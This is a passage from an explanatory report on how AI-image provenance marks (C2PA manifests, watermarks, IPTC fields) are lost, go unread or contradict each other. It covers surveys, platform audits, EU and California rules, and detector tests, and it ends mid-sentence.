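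### Finding a lost manifest

A soft binding, the watermark or fingerprint that leads back to a stored manifest, can restore the lost label. Unlike content sniffing, it works only if the producer of harbour.png put a copy of the manifest in an online repository before publishing the picture. When a reader's software finds no manifest in the small version, it has to look up the matching record in that repository.

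This resembles AppleDouble in that the contents are in one place and the label is in another. The link between them is more robust, because it depends on the picture itself rather than the file's location. Moving or renaming harbour.png doesn't break the link.

The recovered manifest is still that of the original file, and its hash does not match the resized copy. Only the watermark or fingerprint connects the two, and that connection is probabilistic. C2PA warns that a soft binding may associate one manifest with several pictures, or several manifests with one picture. IPTC suggests storing a thumbnail of the original in the repository so that people can check that the record belongs to the right image.

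The scheme has several other requirements:

- **A repository.** Somebody has to run the database and pay for it for as long as people might want to check the picture. IPTC notes that these databases can be costly to maintain.
- **A watermark or fingerprint that still works.** According to IPTC, it can be made to survive simple changes such as cropping, rotation, colour adjustment and screenshots. But all current methods sometimes miss a real match or report a false one.
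- **A reader that asks.** Most people's software does not look for Content Credentials at all unless they install a browser plug-in. Software that does look has to know which watermark to look for, and there are many.

The last problem arises because most watermark makers keep their methods secret to make the marks harder to remove. C2PA's specification currently requires a checking program to query every watermarking system on an approved list. One proposed shortcut is to add a second watermark, in an open format such as Adobe's TrustMark, that only identifies which system to query. Anyone can study TrustMark and work out how to erase it, so IPTC regards it as protection against accidental loss only. That protection would be enough for a picture that a news site has merely resized.

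### How many manifests reach readers

IPTC runs a monthly survey to measure how much photo metadata remains when news sites publish images. Its *About Metawatch* (2026) explains the method. For each of several hundred publishers, a program takes up to 20 recent articles, downloads only the lead image from each, and checks it for ordinary metadata and C2PA manifests.

In the July 2026 run, the program found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. According to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026), 13 were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one had a signature that verified but a hash that did not match, as in step 4 above. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two, so no camera maker or newspaper had signed any.

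Most of the 99.78% of pictures without a manifest probably never had one, since only some recent cameras and programs write them, so the figure should not be read as the share of manifests lost. IPTC concedes that it cannot easily tell a picture that lost its metadata from one that never had any, because it sees only the published copy.

Photographers and picture agencies have routinely embedded ordinary metadata for decades, so its survival rate gives a rough idea of how much of the shortage of manifests is due to loss. In the same run, 11.4% of images had any IPTC metadata. IPTC's *Per-field breakdown* records the photographer's name, the most common field, on 7.1% of images and the Digital Source Type on just one image. IPTC concludes that publishers and their delivery networks are discarding metadata that was almost certainly there earlier. If every picture had started with ordinary metadata,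 and manifests had survived at the same rate, about 2% of the pictures would have started with a manifest. Neither assumption is safe, but the estimate suggests that loss and low adoption both matter, and that a publisher who fixed only the loss would still have few manifests.

The number of images with manifests has since risen. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports manifests in 0.54% of images in the run of 1 November, or about 40 of 7,350, while the share with ordinary metadata had fallen to 9.9%. Of 477 publishers, 377 had none of the ordinary metadata that IPTC scores. Four of the five images sampled from IPTC's own site in November had manifests, but IPTC lists all four as failing validation. It puts them in a different category from images with altered bytes, so resizing was apparently not the cause.

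Results for individual publishers suggest that much of the loss depends on how each one has set up its systems. A 2019 survey by the company IMATAG found credit information on none of USA Today's images and 31% of the Washington Post's. In 2026 IPTC found it on 95% of USA Today's lead images and none of the Post's. The two surveys sampled different kinds of image, and lead images are the most likely to keep their credit, so this difference may explain part of any rise, but it cannot explain the Post's fall. IPTC considers USA Today's change real because the earlier survey would have included lead images too. Over four monthly runs in 2026, nine publishers went from no metadata to some, and eighteen went from some to none.

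### The one field that every system copies

Gruber ended his complaint about Snow Leopard by objecting that storing a file's name and type in a single field, as MS-DOS had done in 1981, was inelegant. That design explains much of the extension's success. An operating system may have no place for a creator code or a resource fork, but it needs a place for names so that users can find their files. Programs that copy, send or archive a file therefore keep its name, and the extension stays with it because most of those programs treat it as just the last few letters of the name. Even the old Macintosh system, in its later versions, included a table for converting between extensions and type codes, as *The Perils of File Typing* notes, because the extension was usually the most reliable sign of type that a file from elsewhere still had.

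Uploading is different, since photo sites often discard the original name along with the metadata. The new file still gets a correct extension, because the program that encodes the image as a JPEG can name it accordingly. But that program cannot determine whether the pixels came from a camera or a generator. A mark of origin therefore cannot be rewritten at each step, as an extension can, and has to be stored in something every site passes on, which for a picture means the pixels.

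## Labels that arrive but are not read

Viewers can see the information in a provenance mark that survives an upload only if the site's software looks for the mark and displays it. Type labels have the same limitation. Windows can use an extension to start the right program only if a program has registered that extension. Since 2025, journalists have tested social media platforms and mostly found that they read the marks on AI-generated pictures and videos inconsistently. Laws that took effect in the European Union and California in August 2026 aim to improve this in different ways.

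### Three tests of social media platforms

In October 2025, The Washington Post generated one video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that the file had a C2PA manifest, which included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". The newspaper then posted the video to eight platforms with the default settings (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). None of them kept the manifest or let users see it. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real, by putting the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the description, which viewers must click to see.

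Posting one clip once to each platform can't show how often a platform labels AI video, and some of the platforms had never promised to label such a clip. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, and Snapchat seemed to have no connection with the standard. Sora's videos also contained an invisible mark, but OpenAI kept the detector for internal use, so no platform could have read the mark.

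Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test at about the same time. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own in-app tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

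In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise on the same five platforms with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. The improvement was not entirely due to the platforms, because Google's generators had meanwhile begun to write C2PA metadata more consistently, so a platform could have labelled more of Google's images without changing its own software.

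### Why a post might have no label

Suppose somebody uploads harbour.png to a platform and it appears without a label. There are at least four possible reasons:

- The generator never wrote a mark.
- The mark was in the original file but disappeared before the platform's software could look for it.
- The mark arrived, and the software did not look for it or could not interpret it.
- The software read the mark, and the platform did not show the result to users.

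Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only for internal purposes.

An audit that records only what was uploaded and what the platform displayed cannot distinguish these cases. Checking the file before posting it, as the Washington Post did, rules out the possibility that the generator never wrote a mark. Downloading the published copy shows whether the mark is still there, but if it is missing, an outsider can't tell whether it was lost before or after the platform checked for it. LinkedIn, for example, reads manifests on pictures and then serves copies without them.

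Indicator found in March that the outcome depended partly on the device used for the upload. The reason may be that a phone app re-encoded pictures before sending them and a desktop browser did not, so some marks were lost before they reached the platform. But the outcome also depended on the generator, which accidental loss explains less well, because an app that discards manifests should discard both OpenAI's and Google's.

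### The same statement in different fields

IPTC (2026) used the March results to work out what each platform was probably reading. OpenAI, Google and Meta all take their description of a picture's origin from IPTC's Digital Source Type list. OpenAI and Google put it inside a C2PA manifest, while Meta AI puts it in the ordinary IPTC metadata field. IPTC's findings for three of the platforms fit together neatly:

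| Platform | What it seems to read | What it labelled | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | C2PA manifests | everything from OpenAI and Google, but not Meta's content | 67% |
| Pinterest | the IPTC field, and the simpler C2PA manifests | content from OpenAI and Meta, but not Google's | 67% |
| Instagram | the IPTC field | some images from Meta | 15 of 105 images |

If Indicator posted about the same number of images from each of the three generators, LinkedIn's 67% would mean that it labelled nearly every image from two of them and almost none from the third, rather than missing a third of AI images at random. On the same assumption, Instagram would have labelled about 35 of the 105 images if it had reliably read Meta's field. It labelled 15, so it probably missed some of Meta's own images too.

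Indicator had concluded that Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, was apparently not adding Content Credentials to pictures made at meta.ai. Those pictures had a mark for Pinterest's purposes but not for LinkedIn's. So whether an auditor records a mark as missing or as present but unread depends on which field the auditor checks.

Pinterest's software could read C2PA, but it could not interpret Google's manifests. According to IPTC, Google and OpenAI use different versions of the specification, and the software could interpret only OpenAI's simpler statements. An old word processor can similarly fail to read a document saved by a newer version.

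Programs that handle files have always had their own lists of the types they recognise, which is why Debian's web servers sent .3g2 videos without a MIME type. A platform that checks only one metadata field misses labels in other fields for much the same reason. The labels are correct and in a standard form, but the receiving program has no rule for them.

The provenance problem ought to be easier to fix. Supporting another file type often meant writing a decoder, whereas a platform that reads manifests needs only to check one more text field, with values it already knows. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the statement in both the manifest and the plain field. IPTC maintains the field and has an interest in its use, but its advice follows from the results. If Google had also filled in the plain field, Pinterest would probably have labelled Google's pictures. A platform might skip that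 field on purpose, though, because anyone can edit it. Users are also unlikely to press for the change, since a picture with an unread mark looks normal, like one that has lost its manifest.

### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems (roughly, the companies that offer the generators) to ensure that their output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The requirement covers images, video, sound and text. The technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as feasible. Systems are exempt if they only assist with standard editing or leave the user's material substantially unchanged.

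These rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had until 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. As of 5 December, the duty had applied to older generators for three days, which is too short to judge how well companies are complying.

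Article 50 does not specify a marking method. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June, fills in much of the detail. Providers that sign it commit to marking most images, audio and video in two ways:

- **Signed metadata.** The file must include a digitally signed statement of whether AI generated or manipulated the content, with the time where the system can supply it.
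- **A watermark.** The content itself must contain an imperceptible mark that is hard to separate from it.

The code requires two layers because, in its drafters' view, no single technique yet meets all four of the law's requirements. A company may use one technique if it can prove that the technique performs as well as two layers. Plain text needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata, and text shorter than 200 tokens (word fragments) needs none. One layer is also enough for certain closed devices that prevent their output from leaving.

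The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) considers it the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata. If so, Meta, which has signed the code, cannot meet its commitments with the unsigned IPTC field alone. It would also have to write a C2PA manifest, and LinkedIn's software might then recognise Meta's pictures.

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission accepts it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, while companies that choose another way must convince the national authorities that it is good enough. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Adobe, Midjourney, TikTok or xAI. The Commission has also issued guidelines on Article 50, but these are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively (DLA Piper, 2026).

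All this gives platforms more marks to read but hardly obliges them to read any. The European Commission's code says that signatories that run a platform or search engine are "encouraged" to make sure it preserves metadata marks, and it defines "encouraged" measures as "purely voluntary". A separate part of Article 50 requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that they did. The code says viewers should be able to notice this label without doing anything, which would rule out a note in a description that they have to open. But the duty falls on the person or organisation that used the generator, not on the platform, and the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. If somebody generates a convincing picture of a real harbour for fun and posts it, the generator's owner is required to have marked it, but Article 50 does not require the poster or the platform to tell viewers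 what the mark indicates.

### Detectors that read only their own marks

The EU's approach relies on detectors instead. Signatories must offer a free tool that checks for every kind of mark they use, and they must open it to the general public if the public may see the content. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on the same day as Article 50, also requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to provide a free public detector.

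Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS then went looking for these tools. They chose thirteen companies above California's threshold:

- Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
- Adobe, Grok, Midjourney and Mistral
- HeyGen and Synthesia, which make AI avatars
- ElevenLabs and Suno, which generate audio
- TikTok

Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests in total. Seven of the thirteen companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the six that did, only one had a detector that correctly identified all the images from its own generator.

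These results come from the month the duty began, before the EU's deadline for existing generators. The standard for success was also strict, since a detector that missed a single image counted the same as one that missed most of them. But the test was in one way fairer than the platform audits, because a single company was responsible for both writing and reading the mark and could not blame another company's choice of field or version.

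The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reviewed the main detection tools that summer and found gaps. OpenAI's detector handled still images and audio but not video, and it could not recognise images OpenAI's tools had made before they began adding watermarks. Google's detector failed on a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated image. Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own images after cropping, according to a Reuters analysis that EBU cites. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

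Each detector also covers only its owner's products. OpenAI has adopted Google's watermark, SynthID, but according to EBU each company's detector works only on that company's content, so users still don't have a shared detector. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, and TikTok looks for C2PA metadata and invisible watermarks from ByteDance's tools.

A negative result is hard to interpret. If Google's detector finds nothing in harbour.png, the picture may have come from a camera, another company's generator, or Google's generator followed by enough editing to destroy the mark. IPTC notes that fact-checkers have had to upload a picture to each company's detector in turn.

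Forensic detection, the code's term for detection that needs no mark, would avoid this problem, much as content sniffing lets a browser do without a correct MIME type. The code's drafters judged such methods too immature to meet the law's standards, so the code lets companies offer them as an extra and restrict the results to verified experts. Nvidia introduced a forensic detector for video in summer 2026, aimed at newsrooms and content moderators. EBU had mixed results with the demonstration version.

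### A signpost to the right detector

The European Commission's code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can choose among four methods:

1. a standard public interface that routes a query to the relevant companies' detectors and returns answers in a common form
2. a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use
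3. a joint detector run by a group of signatories, which any other signatory may join
4. something else that works about as well

A signpost is a type label for watermarks. A browser uses the MIME type image/png to choose its PNG decoder, and a checking program would use a signpost to choose a detector, such as Google's. The code allows the signpost itself to be an imperceptible mark, much like the open watermarks, such as TrustMark, proposed for finding lost manifests.

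Suppose harbour.png has lost its manifest on a news site and a reader wants to check it. With a signpost, the reader's software would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It looks for a manifest and finds none.
2. It runs the public signpost reader on the pixels, which returns the name of a detector.
3. It sends the picture to that detector, or runs the detector on the reader's own computer if the company has published it as software.
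4. It reports the detector's answer.

Without the signpost, the software would have to try every detector it knew. That takes time, may mean sending a private photograph to dozens of companies, and increases the number of false alarms. Suppose each of 50 detectors gave a false alarm on one in every thousand unmarked pictures. If their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on an unmarked picture would be 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. A signpost reader with the same error rate would wrongly send on only 0.1% of unmarked pictures, and the chosen detector would also have to make a mistake to cause a false alarm.

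If only AI companies used signposts, finding one would suggest that a picture was AI-generated, even before a detector ran. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the second draft of the code, from March 2026, required a mark of this kind, a publicly readable watermark, in images, audio and video. The final version made it one of four options.

That choice could recreate the problem with metadata fields. One company might use signposts, a second a query interface and a third a joint detector, and a checking program would have to support all three. To limit this, the code requires, for example, that a joint detector work with other detection systems and that the query interface allow for tools that read signposts. It won't be clear before February whether the different methods will work together in practice.

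A signpost can also be missing or incomplete, like any other type label. If one company's tool generated harbour.png and another's edited it, the picture could contain both companies' watermarks but a signpost to only one. Software that relied only on the signpost would miss the other watermark. A safer program would use the signpost to choose which detector to run first, then try others if that one found nothing.

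The comparison with MIME types is also limited because a browser that knows a file is a PNG can decode it on its own, using a public format, while the signpost may lead only to a company's online service, which has to keep running. The code requires any replacement detector to recognise content marked under the old system. A company that shuts down its detector without replacing it must give it to the authorities but need not release it to the public. A watermark could therefore become unreadable to ordinary users within a few years if its owner went out of business, while anyone can still recognise a PNG from the 1990s by its first eight bytes.

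### California's duty to look

Detectors and signposts help people who already suspect a picture and check it. Most people who scroll past harbour.png will do neither, so for them it matters more whether the platform checks automatically.

From 1 January 2027, California's Act will require large online platforms to detect embedded provenance data and offer an interface that clearly identifies it (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). Platforms must also not strip provenance data that complies with the standards, according to Katz (*AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next*, 2026). Katz, who works for Encypher, a company that sells provenance technology, expects this rule to make metadata last much longer.

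The Act covers more of the reasons a label may be missing than Article 50 does. Since August, it has required large AI companies to put a hidden disclosure in their images, video and audio that identifies the generator and the date. From January, a platform that discards the disclosure, ignores it or reads it without showing it could be breaking the law. Platforms still can't read marks lost before upload, such as a manifest that disappears when somebody takes a screenshot.

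How much the new duty changes will depend partly on its reference to standards. A C2PA manifest should qualify easily, but a company's private watermark may not. A platform might then have no duty to look for the watermark, even if it is the only mark that would survive a screenshot.

It is also unclear what counts as showing the result. The Washington Post quotes the Act as requiring platforms to make the information "conspicuously available". The Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), a statement from the law's author, describes users being able to inspect content within the platform. A button that opens the details might satisfy that description, but few people may press it. In August, the legislature was still considering a bill, AB 2713, on how platforms display provenance data and whether they preserve it in files that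 users download.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A platform with one continuing violation would owe about $1.8 million a year, which is very little for a company the size of Meta. If the courts treated every unlabelled post as a violation, the total could be very large.

A legal duty has a better chance of working here than the W3C's rule about the Content-Type header had with browsers. Following that rule made browsers break popular websites, and nobody fined browser makers for ignoring it. A platform can read provenance marks without breaking anything. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms have the talent to implement C2PA immediately and "simply need the will to prioritize it". LinkedIn's results support his view. By March it was labelling everything from two of the three generators, though no law required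 it to.

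## Valid labels that contradict the contents

A platform can read one mark correctly and still mislead its users if another signal in the same file contradicts it. Two signals on a file are mismatched when each would be acceptable alone but they cannot both be right. A PNG sent as image/jpeg is a mild example, because the browser can check the bytes and display the picture anyway. A mismatch does more harm when a person or program checks one signal and another program acts on the other. In the browser sniffing attacks, a website's filter approved a file as a picture, and the browser then ran it as a web page.

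### Attachments that turned out to be programs

In May 2000 an email with the subject "ILOVEYOU" began to spread with an attachment named LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs. The real extension was .vbs, which Windows uses for programs written in the scripting language VBScript. Windows hid known file extensions by default, so a typical user saw a name ending in .TXT and expected plain text. When the user opened the attachment, Windows ran it as a program. According to *Exploitation of Hidden File Extensions* (2000), a note from CERT/CC, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, this was the first major attack to disguise a file's extension.

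The program was a worm that used Microsoft Outlook to mail copies of itself to everyone in the user's address books, so most recipients knew the sender. By the afternoon of 8 May, CERT/CC (2000) had reports of more than 500,000 affected computers at over 650 sites. The worm also replaced files on the disk with copies of itself. A picture called harbour.jpg became harbour.jpg.vbs, which still appeared as harbour.jpg if Windows was hiding extensions. Opening it ran the worm again.

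Even when users told Windows to show extensions, a separate registry setting kept some hidden, including .SHS, the extension for a type of file that could contain programs. Another email attack soon used the name LIFE_STAGES.TXT.SHS.

The hidden extension deprived careful users of the one visible sign that the attachment was a program, but it may not have been the main reason the worm spread. People had reason to open a message that seemed to come from a friend, whatever the attachment was called, and one variant omitted the false .TXT and arrived as "Very Funny.vbs".

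A quarter of a century later, WhatsApp for Windows had a similar flaw. It displayed an attachment according to its MIME type but used the filename extension to choose what would open it (WhatsApp, 2025). If a sender labelled a malicious program image/png but gave it the extension of a program, the recipient would see what looked like a picture in the chat, and opening it could run the program. MITRE's *CVE-2025-30401* (2025), the entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, classifies the flaw as choosing the wrong handler for a file.

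An outside researcher reported the problem through a bug bounty program. WhatsApp fixed it in version 2.2450.6 and had seen no evidence that anyone had exploited it. *CVE-2025-30401* (2025), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity as medium, at 6.7 out of 10. The danger was limited because the recipient had to open the attachment manually.

WhatsApp could have avoided the flaw by using either label consistently. If it had relied only on the MIME type, it would have passed the file to an image viewer, which would have failed to decode it. Relying only on the extension would have shown the recipient that the file was a program, and they could have left it unopened. WhatsApp could also have identified the file from its bytes, since a Windows program and a PNG start with different signatures.

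### A valid manifest on a watermarked image

A picture's bytes usually don't show which of two conflicting claims about its origin is true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) examines images whose manifest and watermark disagree. Both marks can pass their checks because neither check uses the other's result.

Suppose a generator makes harbour.png and puts a watermark in it. Someone then edits the picture in a program that signs a manifest recording the edit but not the picture's AI origin. The signature and hash are valid because the program created them for the edited file, and the watermark is still in the pixels. Nobody had to steal a key or break any cryptography, and according to Nemecek and colleagues, the C2PA specification does not require signers to disclose that AI made a picture.

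The paper sorts images by whether they have a valid manifest and whether a detector finds an AI watermark:

| | No watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| **No valid manifest** | no evidence from either mark | evidence of AI origin, with no recorded history to compare it with |
| **Valid manifest** | only the manifest to go on, as with an ordinary signed photograph | agreement if the manifest discloses AI origin, a contradiction if it does not |

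Nemecek and colleagues call an image with the contradictory combination an "authenticated fake". The name is a little too strong for their example. A person can edit an AI-generated picture, so a manifest that records only the edit may be incomplete rather than false. The manifest and the watermark contradict each other only if the reader takes the manifest as a full account of where the picture came from. A manifest that described the same picture as a camera photograph would contradict the watermark outright.

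### How the joint check performed

The researchers propose to solve this by running both checks and comparing the results. To test the approach, they generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image generator, with its built-in watermark switched off. They then added Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta that stores 256 bits in the pixels. Some copies got a manifest that disclosed the AI origin, and others got one that omitted it.

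They also put watermarked copies through three kinds of ordinary processing before signing them. One was JPEG compression. Another cropped the picture by 10% and stretched it back to its old size. The last imitated a screenshot shared on social media by shrinking the picture, compressing it and enlarging it again. With 500 images in each of seven groups, there were 3,500 test images:

| Watermark | Processing | Manifest | Lowest share of bits recovered from any image |
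|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | none | 41.0% |
| Pixel Seal | none | none | 97.3% |
| Pixel Seal | none | discloses AI origin | 97.3% |
| Pixel Seal | none | omits AI origin | 97.3% |
| Pixel Seal | JPEG compression | omits AI origin | 97.3% |
| Pixel Seal | crop and resize | omits AI origin | 90.2% |
| Pixel Seal | simulated screenshot | omits AI origin | 90.6% |

The detector counted a watermark as present if about 75% or more of the bits matched the expected ones. An unmarked image should match about half by chance, and the unmarked images averaged 50.2%. If each bit were a fair coin toss, the chance of an unmarked image reaching 75% would be less than one in a million billion. The joint check classified all 3,500 images correctly, including the 2,000 watermarked images whose manifests omitted their AI origin.

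Nemecek and colleagues also submitted versions of one image to Content Credentials Verify, a public website that reads manifests. With the accurate manifest, the site identified the image as AI-generated. With the other, it displayed the image as human-edited and did not mention AI. Its only warning was that it did not recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had signed with a certificate they made themselves. They expect a certificate from a recognised issuer would remove the warning, which is likely, but they did not test this.

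The 100% accuracy mostly reflects how well Pixel Seal survives ordinary processing, because the category follows from the table once a detector has read the watermark correctly. All 3,500 images also come from the same 500 pictures, with one generator and one watermark. Pixel Seal is the most robust watermark in its family, and a weaker one might not have survived the same processing. The joint check would then have accepted the picture, because its manifest would have been valid and nothing would have contradicted it.

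The detector was also set up in advance to look for a particular watermark and an expected 256-bit message. A news site checking a stranger's picture would usually know neither. The test included no real photographs and no images with a valid manifest and no watermark, which is the category an ordinary signed photograph belongs to, so it does not show how often the check would wrongly flag an honest photographer's picture.

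### Tools that read both marks

When the paper appeared in March 2026, its authors knew of no deployed system that compared the two marks. Young and colleagues had recommended a procedure that would miss the contradiction. Under this procedure, a checking program looks at the attached manifest first and need not check for a watermark if the signature is valid and the hash matches. Their report lists 60 possible combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. In all 16 with a valid, matching manifest attached, the verdict is "high confidence", even if the watermark is missing or does not lead to a manifest. None of the 16 covers a watermark that leads to a different manifest, although Young and colleagues note that the list is not exhaustive.

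This procedure is a sound test of whether a file is an exact copy of what the signer signed, so an authenticated fake should pass it. Young and colleagues also assume that a secure online service both generates and signs the picture, so the signer has direct evidence of where it came from. An editing program that receives harbour.png from a user lacks that evidence.

OpenAI has since come closer to a joint check. Under the policy in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it adds both a manifest and Google's SynthID watermark to its images, and its public tool looks for both. Other companies' software can also use the check. But the service gives no overall verdict, and *Content provenance*, OpenAI's instructions for developers, tells them to read the two results independently.

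Suppose OpenAI's generator made harbour.png and another company's editing program later signed it without mentioning AI. The service should report the watermark as "detected". It would report OpenAI's AI-generation credentials as "not_detected", because the manifest has a different issuer, but it could still describe the manifest as valid and name that issuer. A developer who combined these details would see the conflict, but the two main results alone would be the same as for a picture that had lost its manifest in an upload.

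Watermark readers have also begun to cover images from more than one company's tools. On 7 October 2026, Google launched a public site, SynthID.com, that can detect images from the tools of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean technology company, according to Novak's *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (2026). This makes a joint check more practical than it was in the summer, when Google's detector recognised only Google's content. But the site would not detect other watermarks, such as Pixel Seal.

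### Real photographs labelled "Made with AI"

In May 2024 Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label across its platforms and made the opposite mistake, labelling real photographs as AI. According to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a summary of Meta's own case study, the company then found the label on content with only minor AI edits, which surprised many of the people who had posted it.

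Meta had applied the label to any picture with the industry's AI tags, even if the tags recorded only a small adjustment. A real photograph of a harbour that had been tidied up with an AI tool in Photoshop could get the same label as a scene generated entirely by AI. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) describes a widespread outcry from photographers.

In July, Meta changed the wording to "AI info". PetaPixel points out that this did not change which pictures got the label, so photographers who had made small edits were still grouped with people who had generated entire pictures. In September, Meta kept the label visible on AI-generated pictures but moved it into the post's menu for pictures that AI had only edited.

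The metadata on these photographs could be accurate. It recorded that an AI tool had been used, but Meta labeled the pictures as made by AI. A better signature or a stronger watermark would not have prevented this mismatch between what the file recorded and what the platform displayed.

A joint check could repeat Meta's mistake. The check by Nemecek and colleagues looks in the manifest for the value that means media made by a trained model. IPTC's list has a different value for existing media edited with generative AI. If a photographer used an AI tool that added a watermark, and the manifest correctly labelled the picture as edited, the check as described would find a watermark without the expected disclosure and classify the photograph as an authenticated fake. The check could accept both values, but it would then need to distinguish trivial edits from deceptive ones.

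Young and colleagues consider how someone might exploit this. An attacker uses an AI tool to change an unimportant detail in a real photograph, and the tool marks the result. A checker that reads only the watermark will report the photograph as AI-generated or modified, which may be enough to discredit it. If the checker also reads the manifest, it can show a thumbnail of the original and the region that changed, so viewers can judge whether the edit matters.

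Working out the extent of an edit is unreliable without such a record. Novak used Google's tools to generate a picture of two American politicians on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's character. Google's chatbot Gemini told him that Grimace had been added to a real photograph, but the whole picture was AI-generated.

### Refuse, warn or trust one mark

A checker can learn more from a mismatch than from a missing mark. A picture may have no manifest because a website resized it, or no watermark because a camera took it, and neither absence is suspicious. If a picture has both a manifest that identifies it as a camera photograph and an AI watermark, something has gone wrong. The signer may have lied or been misled, a photographer may have used an AI tool after signing and re-signed carelessly, or somebody may have copied the watermark from another picture. The detector may also be wrong.

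There is good evidence that detectors make such mistakes. The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini several times about an image posted by the White House. Gemini first reported that the image contained Google's watermark, but in a later test it answered that Google's AI had not made the image. In *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk (2026) found similar reversals for a single video. These errors may come from the chatbot's reporting rather than the watermark itself, but users can't tell which because they see only the answer.

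In October, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the politicians said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation. The politicians' denials are not proof, and an AI feature in a phone or editing app could have changed a picture without their noticing. Still, a platform that removed all five images because of the detector's results would probably have removed some genuine ones.

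Even a low error rate matters when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform receives a million genuine photographs with valid manifests and 100 authenticated fakes, and its detector gives a false alarm on one unmarked picture in a thousand. The joint check would flag about 1,100 pictures, 1,000 of them genuine. This helps an investigator, who would have 1,100 pictures to examine instead of a million. But if the platform refused every flagged picture, it would reject ten genuine photographs for each fake it stopped.

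Refusal makes more sense for file types. People lose little if they can't open a suspicious attachment, but running it could destroy their files. CERT/CC's advice on the ILOVEYOU worm included a mail filter that blocked every attachment with the extension .vbs, whatever the rest of the name looked like. Trusting one label can also be safe for file types, if the program that displays the file and the program that opens it use the same label.

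Trusting one mark works less well for origin. A platform that always trusted the manifest would accept authenticated fakes, and one that always trusted the watermark would repeat Meta's mistake with edited photographs. For a picture on a news site or social media platform, a warning is better if the two conflict. The software should not mark the picture's origin as verified. It should show both results, the signer's name and, if the manifest records it, which part of the picture changed. OpenAI also advises human review before any high-stakes decision.

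This resembles the W3C's proposed "bug" button for mislabelled web pages, but a warning about origin is more useful to viewers because the picture looks the same whichever mark is right. However, Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results, since people may trust weaker ones too much. A short notice that the marks disagree, with details available to those who want them, would partly address that concern.

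Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA could require signing programs to check for an existing watermark before issuing a manifest. If an editing program found an AI watermark in harbour.png, it could decline to sign until the user disclosed the AI origin or asked for a review. This would delay an honest user by only a few minutes, and the file would not get a valid manifest that contradicted its watermark. But the program would need access to a detector for each watermark it had to check for, and a dishonest signer could use software that skipped the check.

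## Forged labels and what a signature proves

Anyone can rename harbour.png to harbour.mp3, and nothing goes wrong until a program tries to play the file. Forging a mark of origin can be nearly as easy, since changing the unsigned Digital Source Type field to "digitalCapture" labels an AI-generated picture as a photograph.

C2PA designed its manifests to make forgery harder. A forger can still write any statement in a manifest, but a checking program should not trust the manifest unless it is signed with a key that an approved company has vouched for.

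### What a checking program checks

A signer keeps a private key secret and uses it to produce signatures, which anyone can check with the matching public key. A company called a certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to a particular product. C2PA keeps a trust list of approved authorities. In a reply to critics of the design, C2PA (2025) points out that secure websites and signed PDFs have long used the same kind of certificate.

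Certificates expire, often while people are still using the pictures. A signer can therefore have a timestamp authority stamp the signature. The authority is an independent server that returns a signed record of when it received the data. A checking program can then confirm that the certificate was current when the signature was stamped, even if it has since expired.

Suppose harbour.png, an AI-generated picture, arrives with a manifest that describes it as a camera photograph. In outline, the program does this:

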